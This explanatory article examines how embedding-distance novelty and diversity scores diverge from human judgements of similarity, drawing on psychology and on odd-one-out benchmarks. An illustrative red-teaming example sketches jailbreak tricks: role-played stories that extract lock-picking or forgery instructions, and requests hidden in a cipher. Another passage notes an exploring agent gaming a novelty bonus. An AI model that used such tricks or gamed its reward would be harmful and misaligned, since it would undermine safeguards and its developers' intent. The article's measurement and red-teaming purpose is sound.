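# When learned embedding distances misjudge what is new to a human

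## How distances in a learned space become scores for novelty and diversity

An embedding is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a trained model assigns to an input such as an image, a sentence or the view from a robot's camera. Similar inputs tend to get similar vectors, so the distance between two embeddings can serve as a rough measure of how much the inputs differ. Researchers use these distances to calculate novelty scores, which measure how far a new item lies from a reference set of items already seen, and diversity scores, which measure how spread out a set of items is. Computers can calculate both for collections too large for people to review, so developers use the scores in place of human judgements that something is new or that a collection is varied.

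Scores computed from embedding distances can stand in for human judgments of novelty and diversity only to the extent that the distances reflect differences people care about. How well the scores work depends on the model, the distance measure, and the formula that combines many distances into one number.

### How training decides what lies close together

Nobody specifies by hand where a photograph of a dog should lie. Its position is a by-product of the task on which the model trained. A common task for images and text is contrastive learning, which Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, analyse mathematically. It starts from positive pairs, two inputs that ought to get similar vectors. For images, the usual recipe is to take one photograph and cut two random crops from it. The model, or encoder,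 turns each crop into a vector of length 1. For one positive pair, the quantity that training tries to make small is

loss = −log( e^(p/τ) / (e^(p/τ) + e^(q₁/τ) + e^(q₂/τ) + …) )

Here p is the dot product of the two crops' vectors, which is large when they point the same way. Each q is the dot product of one crop's vector and the vector of another photograph drawn at random, and τ is a fixed constant. The loss falls when p rises and when the q's fall, so training pulls the two crops together and pushes random photographs apart. Wang and Isola call the first effect alignment and the second uniformity. They prove that as the number of random photographs grows, the loss approaches a sum of two terms, one for alignment and one for uniformity. On a finite dataset no encoder can achieve both perfectly, because perfect alignment would put every crop of a photograph on a single point and leave the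 space between the points empty.

Human judgement enters this procedure only through the rules for choosing pairs. Crops of one photograph differ in framing, so the encoder learns to ignore framing. Two pictures of the same beach taken by different people count as a random pair, so the loss pushes them apart just as it would a picture of a beach and a picture of a bus. Nothing in the loss requires the two beach pictures to end up near each other, but they may well do so anyway, because a network that responds to sand and sea in one picture tends to respond to them in another.

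Other training methods define "close" differently. SPECTER2, an encoder for scientific papers, builds on citation links, so its distances partly reflect which papers cite which. *Visual novelty, curiosity, and intrinsic reward in machine learning and the brain* (Jaegle, Mehrpour and Rust, 2019) describes a method for agents that explore, which trains a network to estimate how far apart in time two images occurred. Two views are close by this measure if an agent sees one soon after the other, whatever they look like.

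### Cosine and Euclidean distance

Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors. For embeddings a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

cosine distance = 1 − cos(a, b)

where a · b is the dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

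‖a − b‖ = √( (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … )

Euclidean and cosine distance can give different nearest neighbours. Take the vector (3, 4) and two candidates, (4, 3) and (6, 8). The Euclidean distances are about 1.41 and 5, so (4, 3) is nearer. The cosine distances are 0.04 and 0, so (6, 8) is nearer, because it points in the same direction as (3, 4) and differs only in length. If every vector has length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, and both give the same nearest neighbours. Items ranked by their average distance to several neighbours can still come out in a different order, because the average of square roots is not generally the square root of the average.

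Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity*, choose cosine distance for scoring music because the length of a vector often has no clear musical meaning. They add that this choice assumes direction holds all the relevant information, which is false where length encodes something like intensity. They also warn of anisotropy, the tendency of many embeddings to crowd into a narrow cone. Inside the cone, even unrelated items have high cosine similarity, and all the distances fall within a small range. A cosine distance of 0.2 may therefore be large for one encoder and trivial for another, so scores are comparable only within the same encoder. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a check for when cosine similarity is reliable for a given encoder.

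Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more basic doubt in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They study linear models simple enough to solve exactly, and show that cosine similarities can depend on the regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model's numbers small during training. For some of these models, equally good solutions to the same training problem give different similarities for the same two items. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they caution that deep networks may have similar problems.

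### Scoring one item: novelty

Let x be a new item, r₁, r₂ and so on the N items of the reference set, and d the chosen distance. The simplest novelty score is the distance to the nearest neighbour:

nearest(x) = the smallest of d(x, r₁), d(x, r₂), …

A single stray item close to x is enough to bring this score down to almost nothing. A steadier version takes the average over the k closest items:

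kNN(x) = (1/k) × Σ d(x, r), summed over the k reference items closest to x

*What Makes an Ideal Quote?* (2026) writes out this formula, with cosine distance, for scoring quotations against a corpus. Taking k all the way up to N gives the mean distance to the whole reference set:

mean(x) = (1/N) × Σ d(x, rᵢ), summed over all N reference items

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) applies several such scores to an AI agent's successive attempts at a machine-learning engineering task. It embeds the agent's plan together with the code it ran, and measures the distance to the nearest earlier attempt, the mean distance to all earlier attempts, and the distance to their centroid (the average of their vectors). For vectors of length 1, the mean cosine distance from a new item x is 1 − R × cos(x, c), where c is the centroid and R is its length. The mean distance and the distance to the centroid therefore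 rank new items in the same order when the reference set is fixed.

The nearest-neighbour distance can rank items quite differently from the mean distance. Suppose the reference set holds 99 practically identical photographs of a dog and one photograph of a car, with a cosine distance of 0.8 between dog and car. An exact copy of the car photograph has a nearest-neighbour distance of 0, but its mean distance is 0.79. Its average distance to the five nearest neighbours is 0.64, because four of those five are dogs. The nearest-neighbour distance measures whether the collection already holds something like the new item, while the mean distance measures how much the item differs from the bulk of the collection, so even a duplicate can have a high mean distance.

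Every novelty score also depends on the size and contents of the reference set. Adding items can lower a nearest-neighbour distance or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, so scores drift downwards as a collection grows, even if new items are as original as before. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) compares each article with its 10 nearest neighbours from the two preceding years, then standardises the scores within each year to remove the drift. The standardised scores show where an article stood among that year's articles, but not whether novelty as a whole rose or fell. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) compares each year's new skin images with all images from earlier years. For a baseline, it samples the earlier images and measures how far they lie from their own neighbours in the same pool. New images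 that score close to the baseline are, by this measure, redundant.

### Scoring a whole set: diversity

A diversity score can do without a reference set, since it compares the items of a set with one another. For text the most common one is mean pairwise distance, the average over all pairs among n items:

mean pairwise distance = (2 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) list it among 21 embedding-based measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. A related measure on their list averages each item's distance to its nearest neighbour within the set. This score depends on local crowding, so it is 0 if every item has an exact duplicate, no matter how many distinct items the set contains.

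Mean pairwise distance quickly approaches a ceiling as the number of different kinds of item grows. In a large set made up of equally big groups, with identical items inside each group and a distance of 1 between groups, two groups score about 0.5, four about 0.75 and eight about 0.875. The measure can also give very different arrangements the same score. Wang and Isola observe that the average dot product reaches its best value for any distribution of vectors whose mean is zero. Two tight clusters on opposite sides of the sphere therefore get the same mean cosine distance as points spread evenly over it.

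The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, takes its form from ecology. Ecologists measure the diversity of a population by the exponential of the entropy of its species shares, a quantity that reads as an effective number of species: a population split evenly among ten species scores 10, and a population of one species scores 1. Items in a dataset do not come sorted into species, so Friedman and Dieng start from similarities. The user picks a similarity function that equals 1 for an item compared with itself, and fills an n × n matrix K with the similarities of all pairs. (The function must be positive semidefinite, a technical condition that rules out negative eigenvalues.) The eigenvalues of K/n, written λ₁ to λₙ, are then non-negative and add up to 1, so they can play the part of the species shares:

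Vendi Score = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ ), with 0 log 0 counted as 0

The result runs from 1, when all items are identical, to n, when every pair has similarity 0.

For two items with similarity s, the matrix K/2 has 1/2 on the diagonal and s/2 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2.

| Similarity s | Eigenvalues | Vendi Score | Mean pairwise distance, 1 − s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
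| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | about 1.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 and 0.05 | about 1.22 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two items with a similarity of 0.5 therefore count as about 1.75 items. Oddly, under cosine similarity, two exactly opposite vectors (s = −1) score 1, the same as two duplicates, because changing the sign of s only swaps the two eigenvalues.

In the example of the equal groups, the Vendi Score is 2, 4 and 8, which matches the number of kinds. Unlike mean pairwise distance, it also takes account of how attributes combine. Friedman and Dieng use toy items with a shape and a colour, whose similarity is 1 if both match, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. Suppose one set has two red circles and two blue squares, and another has one red circle, one red square, one blue circle and one blue square. The mean pairwise distance is two-thirds for both sets, but the Vendi Score is 2 for the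 first and about 2.83 for the second, where colour and shape vary independently. The score also depends on proportions. A set with 90 copies of one item and 10 of another, with similarity 0 between them, scores about 1.38, because a rare kind adds little.

Friedman and Dieng present the free choice of similarity function as a strength because it lets users specify the kind of diversity they mean. In practice, the function is often the cosine similarity between embeddings, so the score counts items as distinct when the encoder happens to separate them.

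### What "new" means to a person

Something is new to a person when it differs from what that person knows in a way that matters for the purpose at hand. The formulas above account for neither the person's knowledge nor their purpose. They compare an item with whatever the developer stored, and training determines how much each difference counts toward the distance.

What a person knows varies a great deal. Rossignol and colleagues give the example of a professional jazz musician who is likely to find a model's jazz unoriginal but might be much more impressed by its hip-hop, a genre the musician hardly knows. They propose approximating a listener's reference set with all the music released since 50 years before the listener's birth, plus classics that everyone in the culture hears. For a 25-year-old born in 2000, that means the music of 1950 to 2025 plus, say, Vivaldi. They acknowledge that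 the estimate is crude. It leaves out what the listener has played or studied, but it is still closer to a human reference set than the training data of the model that wrote the piece.

Which differences matter depends on the purpose of the comparison. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) argue that judging the diversity of a set of images requires first specifying what the images show and which attribute to compare. In their example, bottles may vary in material, shape, and whether they are open or closed. Someone sorting recycling would see variety in a set of closed, cylindrical bottles made of glass, plastic and metal, but someone designing bottle shapes would find them uniform. People's judgments of how similar two items are also change with the other items in view, while the distance between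 the items' stored embeddings stays the same.

Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with novelty.

In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) call an observation novel if nothing close enough to it is in memory, and surprising if it differs from what the observer predicted. A driver who has just pressed the unlock button and finds the car door locked is surprised, even though a locked car door is familiar. *Novelty is not surprise* makes a similar distinction in a model of human decisions, where surprise is a property of the transition from one state to the next and novelty is a property of the state itself. The distance scores described here use no predictions. They would give the locked door a low score because it lies close to every other locked door in the reference set, which correctly reflects its low novelty but does not measure the driver's surprise.

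Rarity is low frequency. Machine-learning methods often call an observation novel when a statistical model gives it a low probability, and Barto and colleagues object to this usage. An event that happened once, years ago, and that a person remembers vividly is rare but would not be new if it happened again. Researchers don't fully agree on this distinction, since *Novelty is not surprise* measures novelty by how infrequently a state has occurred. The second photograph of the car is rare in its collection but not new to anyone who has looked through the collection.

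Novelty and diversity scores do not measure quality. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (2026) fits a probability model to the images from the odd-numbered contests and scores each image from the even-numbered ones by the inverse of its predicted probability. According to the paper, an image in a thinly populated region is statistically unusual but may have no aesthetic value. For example, an image of random coloured dots would be far from every painting in a gallery. For the same reason, Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi Score alongside a measure of quality.

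### False novelty and missed novelty

A novelty score based on distance can be wrong in two ways. It can be high for something that a person judges to be more of the same (false novelty) or low for something that a person judges to be new (missed novelty).

An apple on a kitchen table can illustrate both false novelty and missed novelty. Someone photographs it from one side of the table and then from the other. Many of the pixels change, but it is the same sound apple, so if the encoder places the second picture far from the first, the result is false novelty. A week later, the person takes a third picture from the original spot, and the apple has a small patch of mould near the stem. If the encoder places this picture very close to the first, the result is missed novelty for someone who planned to eat the apple, though a painter who wants a study in red and green might not care about the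 mould.

Scores vary by degree, so deciding whether to keep or discard an item requires a cut-off. A lower cut-off lets through more false novelty, and a higher one causes more missed novelty. No cut-off can correct scores that rank items in the wrong order. If the view from the other side is at a distance of 0.3 from the first picture and the mouldy apple is at 0.05, any cut-off low enough to keep the mouldy apple also keeps the harmless change of angle. Correcting the order requires a different encoder, distance or reference set.

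Which error does more harm depends on the use, and four uses recur in the research. In active learning, developers choose which examples to pay people to label. They may pick those far from the ones already labelled, and false novelty then makes them spend the budget on repeats. Designers of exploring agents give agents a bonus for reaching observations unlike those in their memory, and false novelty lets an agent collect the bonus by circling the apple. In red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail, testers can use distances to look for attacks unlike those they have found, but missed novelty may lead them to discard a new kind of failure because its wording looks familiar. Builders of test sets can use diversity scores to check that their questions are varied, but a set that repeats the same few questions in many different phrasings may pass.

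## Why one distance cannot match every human sense of difference

Once trained, an encoder gives each pair of items a single distance, which stays the same regardless of who uses it or what other items are present. Human judgements of difference are less stable, and philosophers and psychologists have long argued over whether a distance can represent them at all. Ku, Campbell and colleagues consider that literature directly relevant to AI systems that represent information as vectors (*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, 2025).

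### Goodman: similar in what respect?

Goodman (2020), in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, the French edition of an essay first printed in 1970, asks what it could mean to call two things similar. If they need to share only one property, everything is similar to everything else, and if they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. Counting shared properties also fails if every class of objects counts as a property, because all pairs are then equally similar. In a world of three objects, for example, any two share exactly two properties, membership in the class of just those two and membership in the class of all three. In a world of n objects, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

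Goodman argues that the importance of a property changes with the person and the occasion, so giving more weight to important properties does not solve the problem. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the suitcases, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owners care about their destination. In another example, two glasses hold clear liquids and a third holds a bright red one. The two clear liquids look most alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid, while the red liquid is water with vegetable dye. A thirsty person should therefore group the red liquid with the clear water. For Goodman, a claim of similarity is ambiguous until the context or the speaker supplies the respect in which things are similar, and once someone names the shared property, the word "similar" adds nothing.

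The counting argument doesn't apply directly to embeddings, because an encoder does not treat all classes of objects equally. It responds strongly to some properties and hardly at all to others, so its distances vary. But training has then already fixed the weights that Goodman says depend on the person and the occasion. An embedding distance measures similarity in some particular respect, even if nobody has named that respect or could easily name it.

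Goodman also has an example that bears on diversity scores. Three discs are half red and half blue, half blue and half yellow, and half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. In a second set, the discs are red and blue, red and yellow, and red and green. Each pair again shares exactly one colour, but red appears on all three. If similarity is the fraction of colours that two discs share, every pair in both sets scores 0.5. Mean pairwise distance and the Vendi Score are then the same for both sets, because these measures depend only on pairwise similarities. But someone who wanted a set without a common theme would accept only the first.

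### Tversky: asymmetry and context

Goodman argued from examples, while Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, ran experiments to test whether human similarity has the properties of a distance. One of these properties is symmetry, which means that the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. When Tversky asked 69 Israeli students which of two phrases they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and only 3 chose the reverse. Two groups of 77 students then rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, each group seeing the countries in the opposite order. On average, students gave higher ratings when they judged how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one.

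Tversky and Yoav Cohen found the same effect in perception. They flashed pairs of block letters on a screen for about a millisecond each, and 32 people said whether the two letters were the same. One letter in each pair was a standard that the participants knew in advance. When the other letter was contained in the standard, as F is contained in E, people wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time. When it was the standard with something added, they did so 12.4% of the time, so additions were somewhat easier to notice than omissions. The distance between E and F is the same whichever one is stored, so it gives a new E and a new F the same novelty.

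Distances must also satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance from a to c cannot exceed the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. Tversky offers a counterexample based on William James. Jamaica is like Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was like Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. Tversky admits that such cases do not strictly refute the inequality, because similarity ratings have no fixed zero and unit. Cosine distance does not obey the inequality. Vectors at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees have cosine distances of 0.29 between neighbours and 1 between the outer two. The angles do obey it, so two items that both lie very close to a third must still lie fairly close to each other.

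Tversky proposed replacing distances with the contrast model, which describes each object as a set of features:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

S(a, b) is the similarity of a to b. A ∩ B is the set of features they share, A − B is the set that only a has, and B − A is the set that only b has. The function f measures how prominent each set is, and θ, α and β are the weights, zero or more, given to the three sets in that order. Tversky suggests that people judging how similar a is to b concentrate on a, so α is larger than β. Suppose f is 4 for the shared features, 1 for those only a has, and 3 for those only b has. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of a to b is 4 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 2.6, but the similarity of b to a is 4 − 2.4 − 0.2 = 1.4.

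The model also allows a pair to be both more similar and more different than another pair. In one experiment, Tversky had students compare the pair East and West Germany with the pair Ceylon and Nepal. When he asked one group which pair was more alike, 67% picked the Germanys. When he asked a second group which pair differed more, 70% also picked the Germanys. The students knew more about the Germanys, so they could think of more shared features and more differences. Tversky's explanation is that people give shared features more weight when they look for similarity than when they look for difference. Cosine distance cannot reproduce this result because it is 1 minus cosine similarity. Using it to find new items means assuming that a judgement of novelty is the reverse of a judgement of similarity. This assumption often holds well. When Tversky collected separate ratings of similarity and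 difference for 21 pairs of countries, their correlation was −0.98.

Euclidean distance ignores the features two items share. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are about 1.41 apart, and giving both a third coordinate of 1 doesn't change that distance. It does reduce their cosine distance from 1 to 0.5. Cosine distance is closer to the contrast model in this respect, though it is still symmetric.

Tversky's finding about context matters most for reference sets. He asked students which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and changed only one of the three options.

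| Choices | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Replacing Poland with Norway made Hungary, instead of Sweden, the country most often chosen as most similar to Austria. With stored embeddings, the new third country could become Austria's nearest neighbour, but the swap could never reverse the order of Sweden and Hungary. The average shift across 20 such comparisons was 9 percentage points, so Austria was an unusually clear case. In another experiment, students rated pairs of neighbouring countries as more similar when the list mixed European and American pairs than when all the pairs came from one continent. Tversky's explanation is that "European" becomes a useful feature only when some of the countries are not European. Someone looking through a growing collection may therefore start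 to see older items as more alike, even though their embedding distances stay the same.

The contrast model has its own difficulty, because someone has to choose the features. According to *On the similarity of features*, people identify features by judging similarity, so no list of features can be independent of context. *Respects for Similarity* quotes an argument by Murphy and Medin that feature weights change with the context and the task, so there is no unique answer to how similar two objects are. Replacing vectors with lists of features would not remove Goodman's problem.

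### Nosofsky: one space with changing weights

In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky defended the geometric approach with an important amendment. Items keep their positions in the space, but attention stretches some dimensions and shrinks others according to the task. One way to write this is

distance(x, y) = √( (w₁(x₁ − y₁))² + (w₂(x₂ − y₂))² + … )

where each w is the weight of one dimension in the current context.

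In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky used 16 stimuli whose dimensions people can attend to separately, as they can with the colour and shape of a figure. He built a map of the stimuli from the mistakes people made in identifying them, then used this one map to predict how people would sort the same stimuli in four different categorisation tasks. The predictions were accurate, but they relied on assuming that attention changes the similarities from one task to another.

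Changing weights can account for much of Tversky's evidence. Jamaica is close to Cuba when geography has a high weight, and Cuba is close to Russia when politics does, so each context can have a proper distance even though no single distance fits both. Asymmetry is harder to explain, because a weighted distance is symmetric unless swapping the two items also changes the weights. Nosofsky's evidence also comes from a few simple stimuli with known dimensions, whereas photographs and essays differ in many ways. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to image encoders in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*. They improved predictions of people's odd-one-out choices by up to 15% by letting a context image change the weights.

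A fixed distance has only one set of weights, so it can rank items in the wrong order for some users. Suppose testers already know a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to pick a lock by asking it to play a burglar in a story. This reference prompt is at (0, 0), where the first coordinate represents the topic of the request and the second the mechanism of the attack. Prompt A uses the same story trick to ask how to forge a passport, and is at (3, 0). Prompt B asks about locks again but hides the question in a cipher, and is at (0, 1).

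| Prompt | Difference in topic | Difference in mechanism | Distance with equal weights | Distance with weights 0.1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With equal weights, A is three times as far from the reference as B. B ranks above A when mechanism has more than three times the weight of topic. A tester who wants to find new ways around the chatbot's safeguards might give topic a weight of 0.1 and mechanism a weight of 2, and would then rank B as much newer. Someone who needs a list of the dangerous topics the chatbot will discuss could reasonably prefer the equal-weight ranking. No single score can satisfy both people, because it has to put A first, put B first, or tie them.

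### Errors that learned spaces add

An encoder may produce a poor ranking even for one person with one purpose, because its training does not shape the space for measuring distances. Four geometric problems can arise, each of which can be illustrated with simple invented numbers.

Some embedding directions may be irrelevant to the task the encoder was trained on. Suppose only one direction matters for the task, while 100 others carry leftover variation, such as lighting in photographs or sentence length in texts. One pair of items differs only in the direction that matters, by 1, so its Euclidean distance is 1. Another pair matches in that direction but differs by 0.2 in each of the others, so its distance is √(100 × 0.2²) = 2. The many trivial differences outweigh the important one, which leads to false novelty. A classifier that uses the same embeddings can learn to give the leftover directions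 zero weight, but a plain distance includes them all, so an encoder can do very well on classification and still produce misleading distances.

The narrow cone, or anisotropy, squeezes all the cosine distances into a small range and can also change their order. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) point the same way, so their cosine distance is 0, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine distance of 1. Adding an extra coordinate of 10 to all three vectors puts them in a narrow cone. The first pair's distance becomes about 0.018 and the second pair's about 0.010, so the pair that was closer is now farther apart. Subtracting the shared component before measuring the angles would restore the original order.

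Hubs are items that lie close to many others. In a space with many dimensions, items scattered independently around a centre tend to be about 1.41 times as far from one another as from the centre. An item at the centre, perhaps a blurry photograph or a very generic sentence, is therefore closer to most of the others than they are to one another. (If all vectors have length 1, an item that points in the collection's average direction can have the same effect.) Suppose the reference set contains such an item, at a distance of 1 from everything else. If one new item's next-closest match is 1.1 away and another's is 1.4 away, both get a nearest-neighbour score of 1, and a cut-off above 1 would flag neither as new.

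The fourth problem is the arbitrary scaling that Steck and colleagues identified in linear models. Consider a recommender system that predicts how much a user will like a film from the dot product of their vectors. Multiplying the first coordinate of every film vector by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every user vector by 3 leaves all the predictions unchanged. But it moves two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (3, 1) and (3, −1), which reduces the cosine distance between them from 1 to 0.2. When the training penalty depends only on the product of the user and film vectors, both versions have the same loss.

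For a model with as many dimensions as items, Steck and colleagues derived a permitted scaling that gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of 0, so all items would seem equally new. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and found that three scalings of the same solution produced very different patterns of similarity between the items.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts this result but attributes the problem to the training method rather than to cosine similarity. Keeping every item's vector at length 1 during training generally prevents the arbitrary scaling, because stretching some coordinates would change the lengths. Setting the lengths to 1 after training does not help, because the scaling has already changed the vectors' directions. Contrastive encoders such as CLIP, which places images and captions in one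 space, set the lengths to 1 inside the loss, so Bouhsine argues that they avoid the problem. The proof overlooks some special arrangements. For example, if all items lie at the four points (±0.71, ±0.71), an unequal rescaling can leave every length at 1. A large and varied collection is unlikely to be arranged this way.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the more general point that any reversible linear change of coordinates preserves the information in a set of embeddings but can change their cosine similarities. Two encoders may therefore hold the same information but rank different items as most novel.

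Bouhsine's remedy removes the ambiguity, but a unique distance can still be the wrong one for a particular person. Steck and colleagues analyse a second training penalty that does give unique cosine similarities, and leave open whether those are the best measure of similarity in meaning. The angles between a contrastive encoder's vectors are also well defined, but they reflect the choice of training pairs, which may have little to do with what the user wants to find.

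### Why picking the highest scores magnifies error

Systems that look for novelty usually keep only the highest-scoring items. An item can score highly because it is new to people or because an error raised its score, so strict selection favours both kinds of item.

A simple model can show the size of the effect. Suppose the novelty score and human-judged novelty are jointly normal with correlation r, and each is measured in standard deviations from its average. Items with a score of s then have an average human-judged novelty of r × s, however high s is. The top 1% of scores average about 2.67, so items selected from that group have an average human-judged novelty about 2.67r standard deviations above the overall average.

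| Items kept | Average score | Average human novelty if r = 0.2 | Average human novelty if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.35 | 1.40 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.53 | 2.13 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 0.67 | 2.69 |

Stricter selection finds items that are more novel to people, but scores rise faster than human novelty. At r = 0.2, the gap between score and human novelty grows from 0.64 for the top half to 2.69 for the top 0.1%. At the same r, about three in ten of the items in the top 1% by score are less novel to people than the average item in the pool, and only about 3% are among the 1% that people would find most novel, compared with 1% for a random choice.

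The calculation fails if the relation between the score and human novelty changes among the highest scores. Suppose 99% of a collection is ordinary images for which r is 0.8, and the other 1% is corrupted files. These files all score 4 standard deviations above the ordinary mean, but people find them no more novel than an average image. The correlation over the whole collection is still about 0.74, so the calculation would predict an average human novelty of about 2.0 for the top 1%. But the top 1% is almost entirely corrupted files, so its average is close to 0. The calculation can also underestimate novelty, if the highest scores belong to a small group of items that really are new.

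The calculation also assumes a fixed pool of items. A program that generates or searches for items with high scores can find kinds of error that the pool did not contain, so the correlation in the old pool is weak evidence about the new items.

### When a fixed distance can still work

Embedding distances may still be useful for judging novelty. Goodman accepts that similarity can be perfectly definite in ordinary conversation. Tversky writes that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others. Nosofsky's results suggest that one map can serve several tasks if the weights suit each task.

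Another of Tversky's experiments shows that average human judgements can be fairly predictable within a single task, even when people have not agreed on how to compare the items. One group of 48 students rated the similarity of all pairs of 12 vehicles, including a bus, a raft and a sled, and a separate group of 40 listed each vehicle's features. A formula based on how often the second group mentioned shared and distinctive features had a correlation of 0.87 with the first group's average ratings. But averages can hide disagreements between individuals, and familiar vehicles may suggest an obvious basis for comparison where other material does not. When Albuquerque and colleagues asked people to compare the diversity of image sets without naming an attribute, the answers were no better than chance.

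A distance is most likely to work when its users share a purpose, compare items against the same kind of reference set, and care about differences that the encoder registers. If all the testers in the chatbot example are looking for new mechanisms, they could judge a sample of prompts and use those judgements to estimate the weights. Colleagues who want to map dangerous topics would need different weights. Goodman cautions that laboratory comparisons create a standard of similarity as much as they reveal one. The testers should therefore collect their judgements under the conditions in which they will use the score, and include plenty of prompts from the top of the ranking, where the system will choose.

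## Where models and people group things differently

Psychologists have collected millions of judgements about how similar everyday objects are, and researchers use them to check encoders. Many of these judgements come from the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. To get an encoder's answer, researchers calculate the similarity of its embeddings for each of the three pairs, usually as a dot product, and pick the item left out of the most similar pair. Random guesses would match a person's answer a third of the time.

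Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, show photographs of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat, because background colour and texture weigh more heavily in their embeddings. These models therefore place the fox closer to the starfish than to the cat. If a collection contained only the fox, a novelty score based on the same similarities would rank the cat as more novel than the starfish, and most people would rank them the other way round. The choice doesn't settle every ranking, though, because picking the starfish doesn't show whether the fox or the cat differs more from it.

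### THINGS and the noise ceiling

The best-known collection of odd-one-out judgements uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 objects, and contains 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people. The objects can form more than a billion triplets, so the answers cover less than half a percent of them, and typically only one person judged each triplet that was shown.

*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains why it helps to use so many objects. The third object in a triplet acts as a context for the other two. People may group tomato and milk together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. Pooling answers over many third objects gives a general-purpose similarity for each pair, but it also averages away much of the context effect that Tversky found.

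People often disagree about the odd one out in a triplet, so no model can match all of their answers. Researchers use the level of agreement between people to estimate the highest score a model could be expected to reach, called the noise ceiling. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) describes how this was done for THINGS. Thirty people judged the same 1,000 triplets, and the researchers compared each person's answer with the most common answer among the other 29. The two matched 67.8% of the time on average. An encoder that matches 60% of the answers in THINGS is therefore only about 8 percentage points below the ceiling.

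A model can exceed the ceiling if researchers score it against the majority answer. Suppose that 60% of people choose the same item on every triplet. A person picked at random matches the majority answer 60% of the time, but a model that always gives that answer scores 100%. This would only mean that the model predicts the majority better than a typical person does. If researchers instead score the model against individual answers, as with THINGS, it can't do better than 60% in the long run.

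### Reliable at category boundaries, unreliable across categories

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues asked which kinds of distinction encoders get wrong. They collected a new set of odd-one-out judgements, called Levels, using photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The final data came from 473 people, with five judging each triplet of images. A coarse triplet shows three different categories, a fine-grained triplet shows three images from one category, and a class-boundary triplet shows two images from one category and one from another.

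The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each encoder matched the majority of people. Each arrow points from the original encoder's score to its score after AligNet, a training procedure described below.

| Encoder | What it trained on | Coarse | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small) | labelling ImageNet photographs | 40 → 67 | 51 → 59 | 92 → 94 |
| ViT-B (medium) | labelling ImageNet photographs | 36 → 68 | 46 → 60 | 89 → 94 |
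| ViT-L (large) | labelling ImageNet photographs | 35 → 69 | 41 → 60 | 94 → 94 |
| CapPa | writing captions | 43 → 66 | 49 → 60 | 70 → 93 |
| SigLIP | matching images to captions | 47 → 68 | 53 → 61 | 82 → 94 |
| DINOv1 | images without labels | 52 → 66 | 63 → 63 | 90 → 94 |
| DINOv2 | images without labels | 57 → 69 | 58 → 62 | 90 → 93 |
| Agreement among people | | 62 | 66 | 89 |

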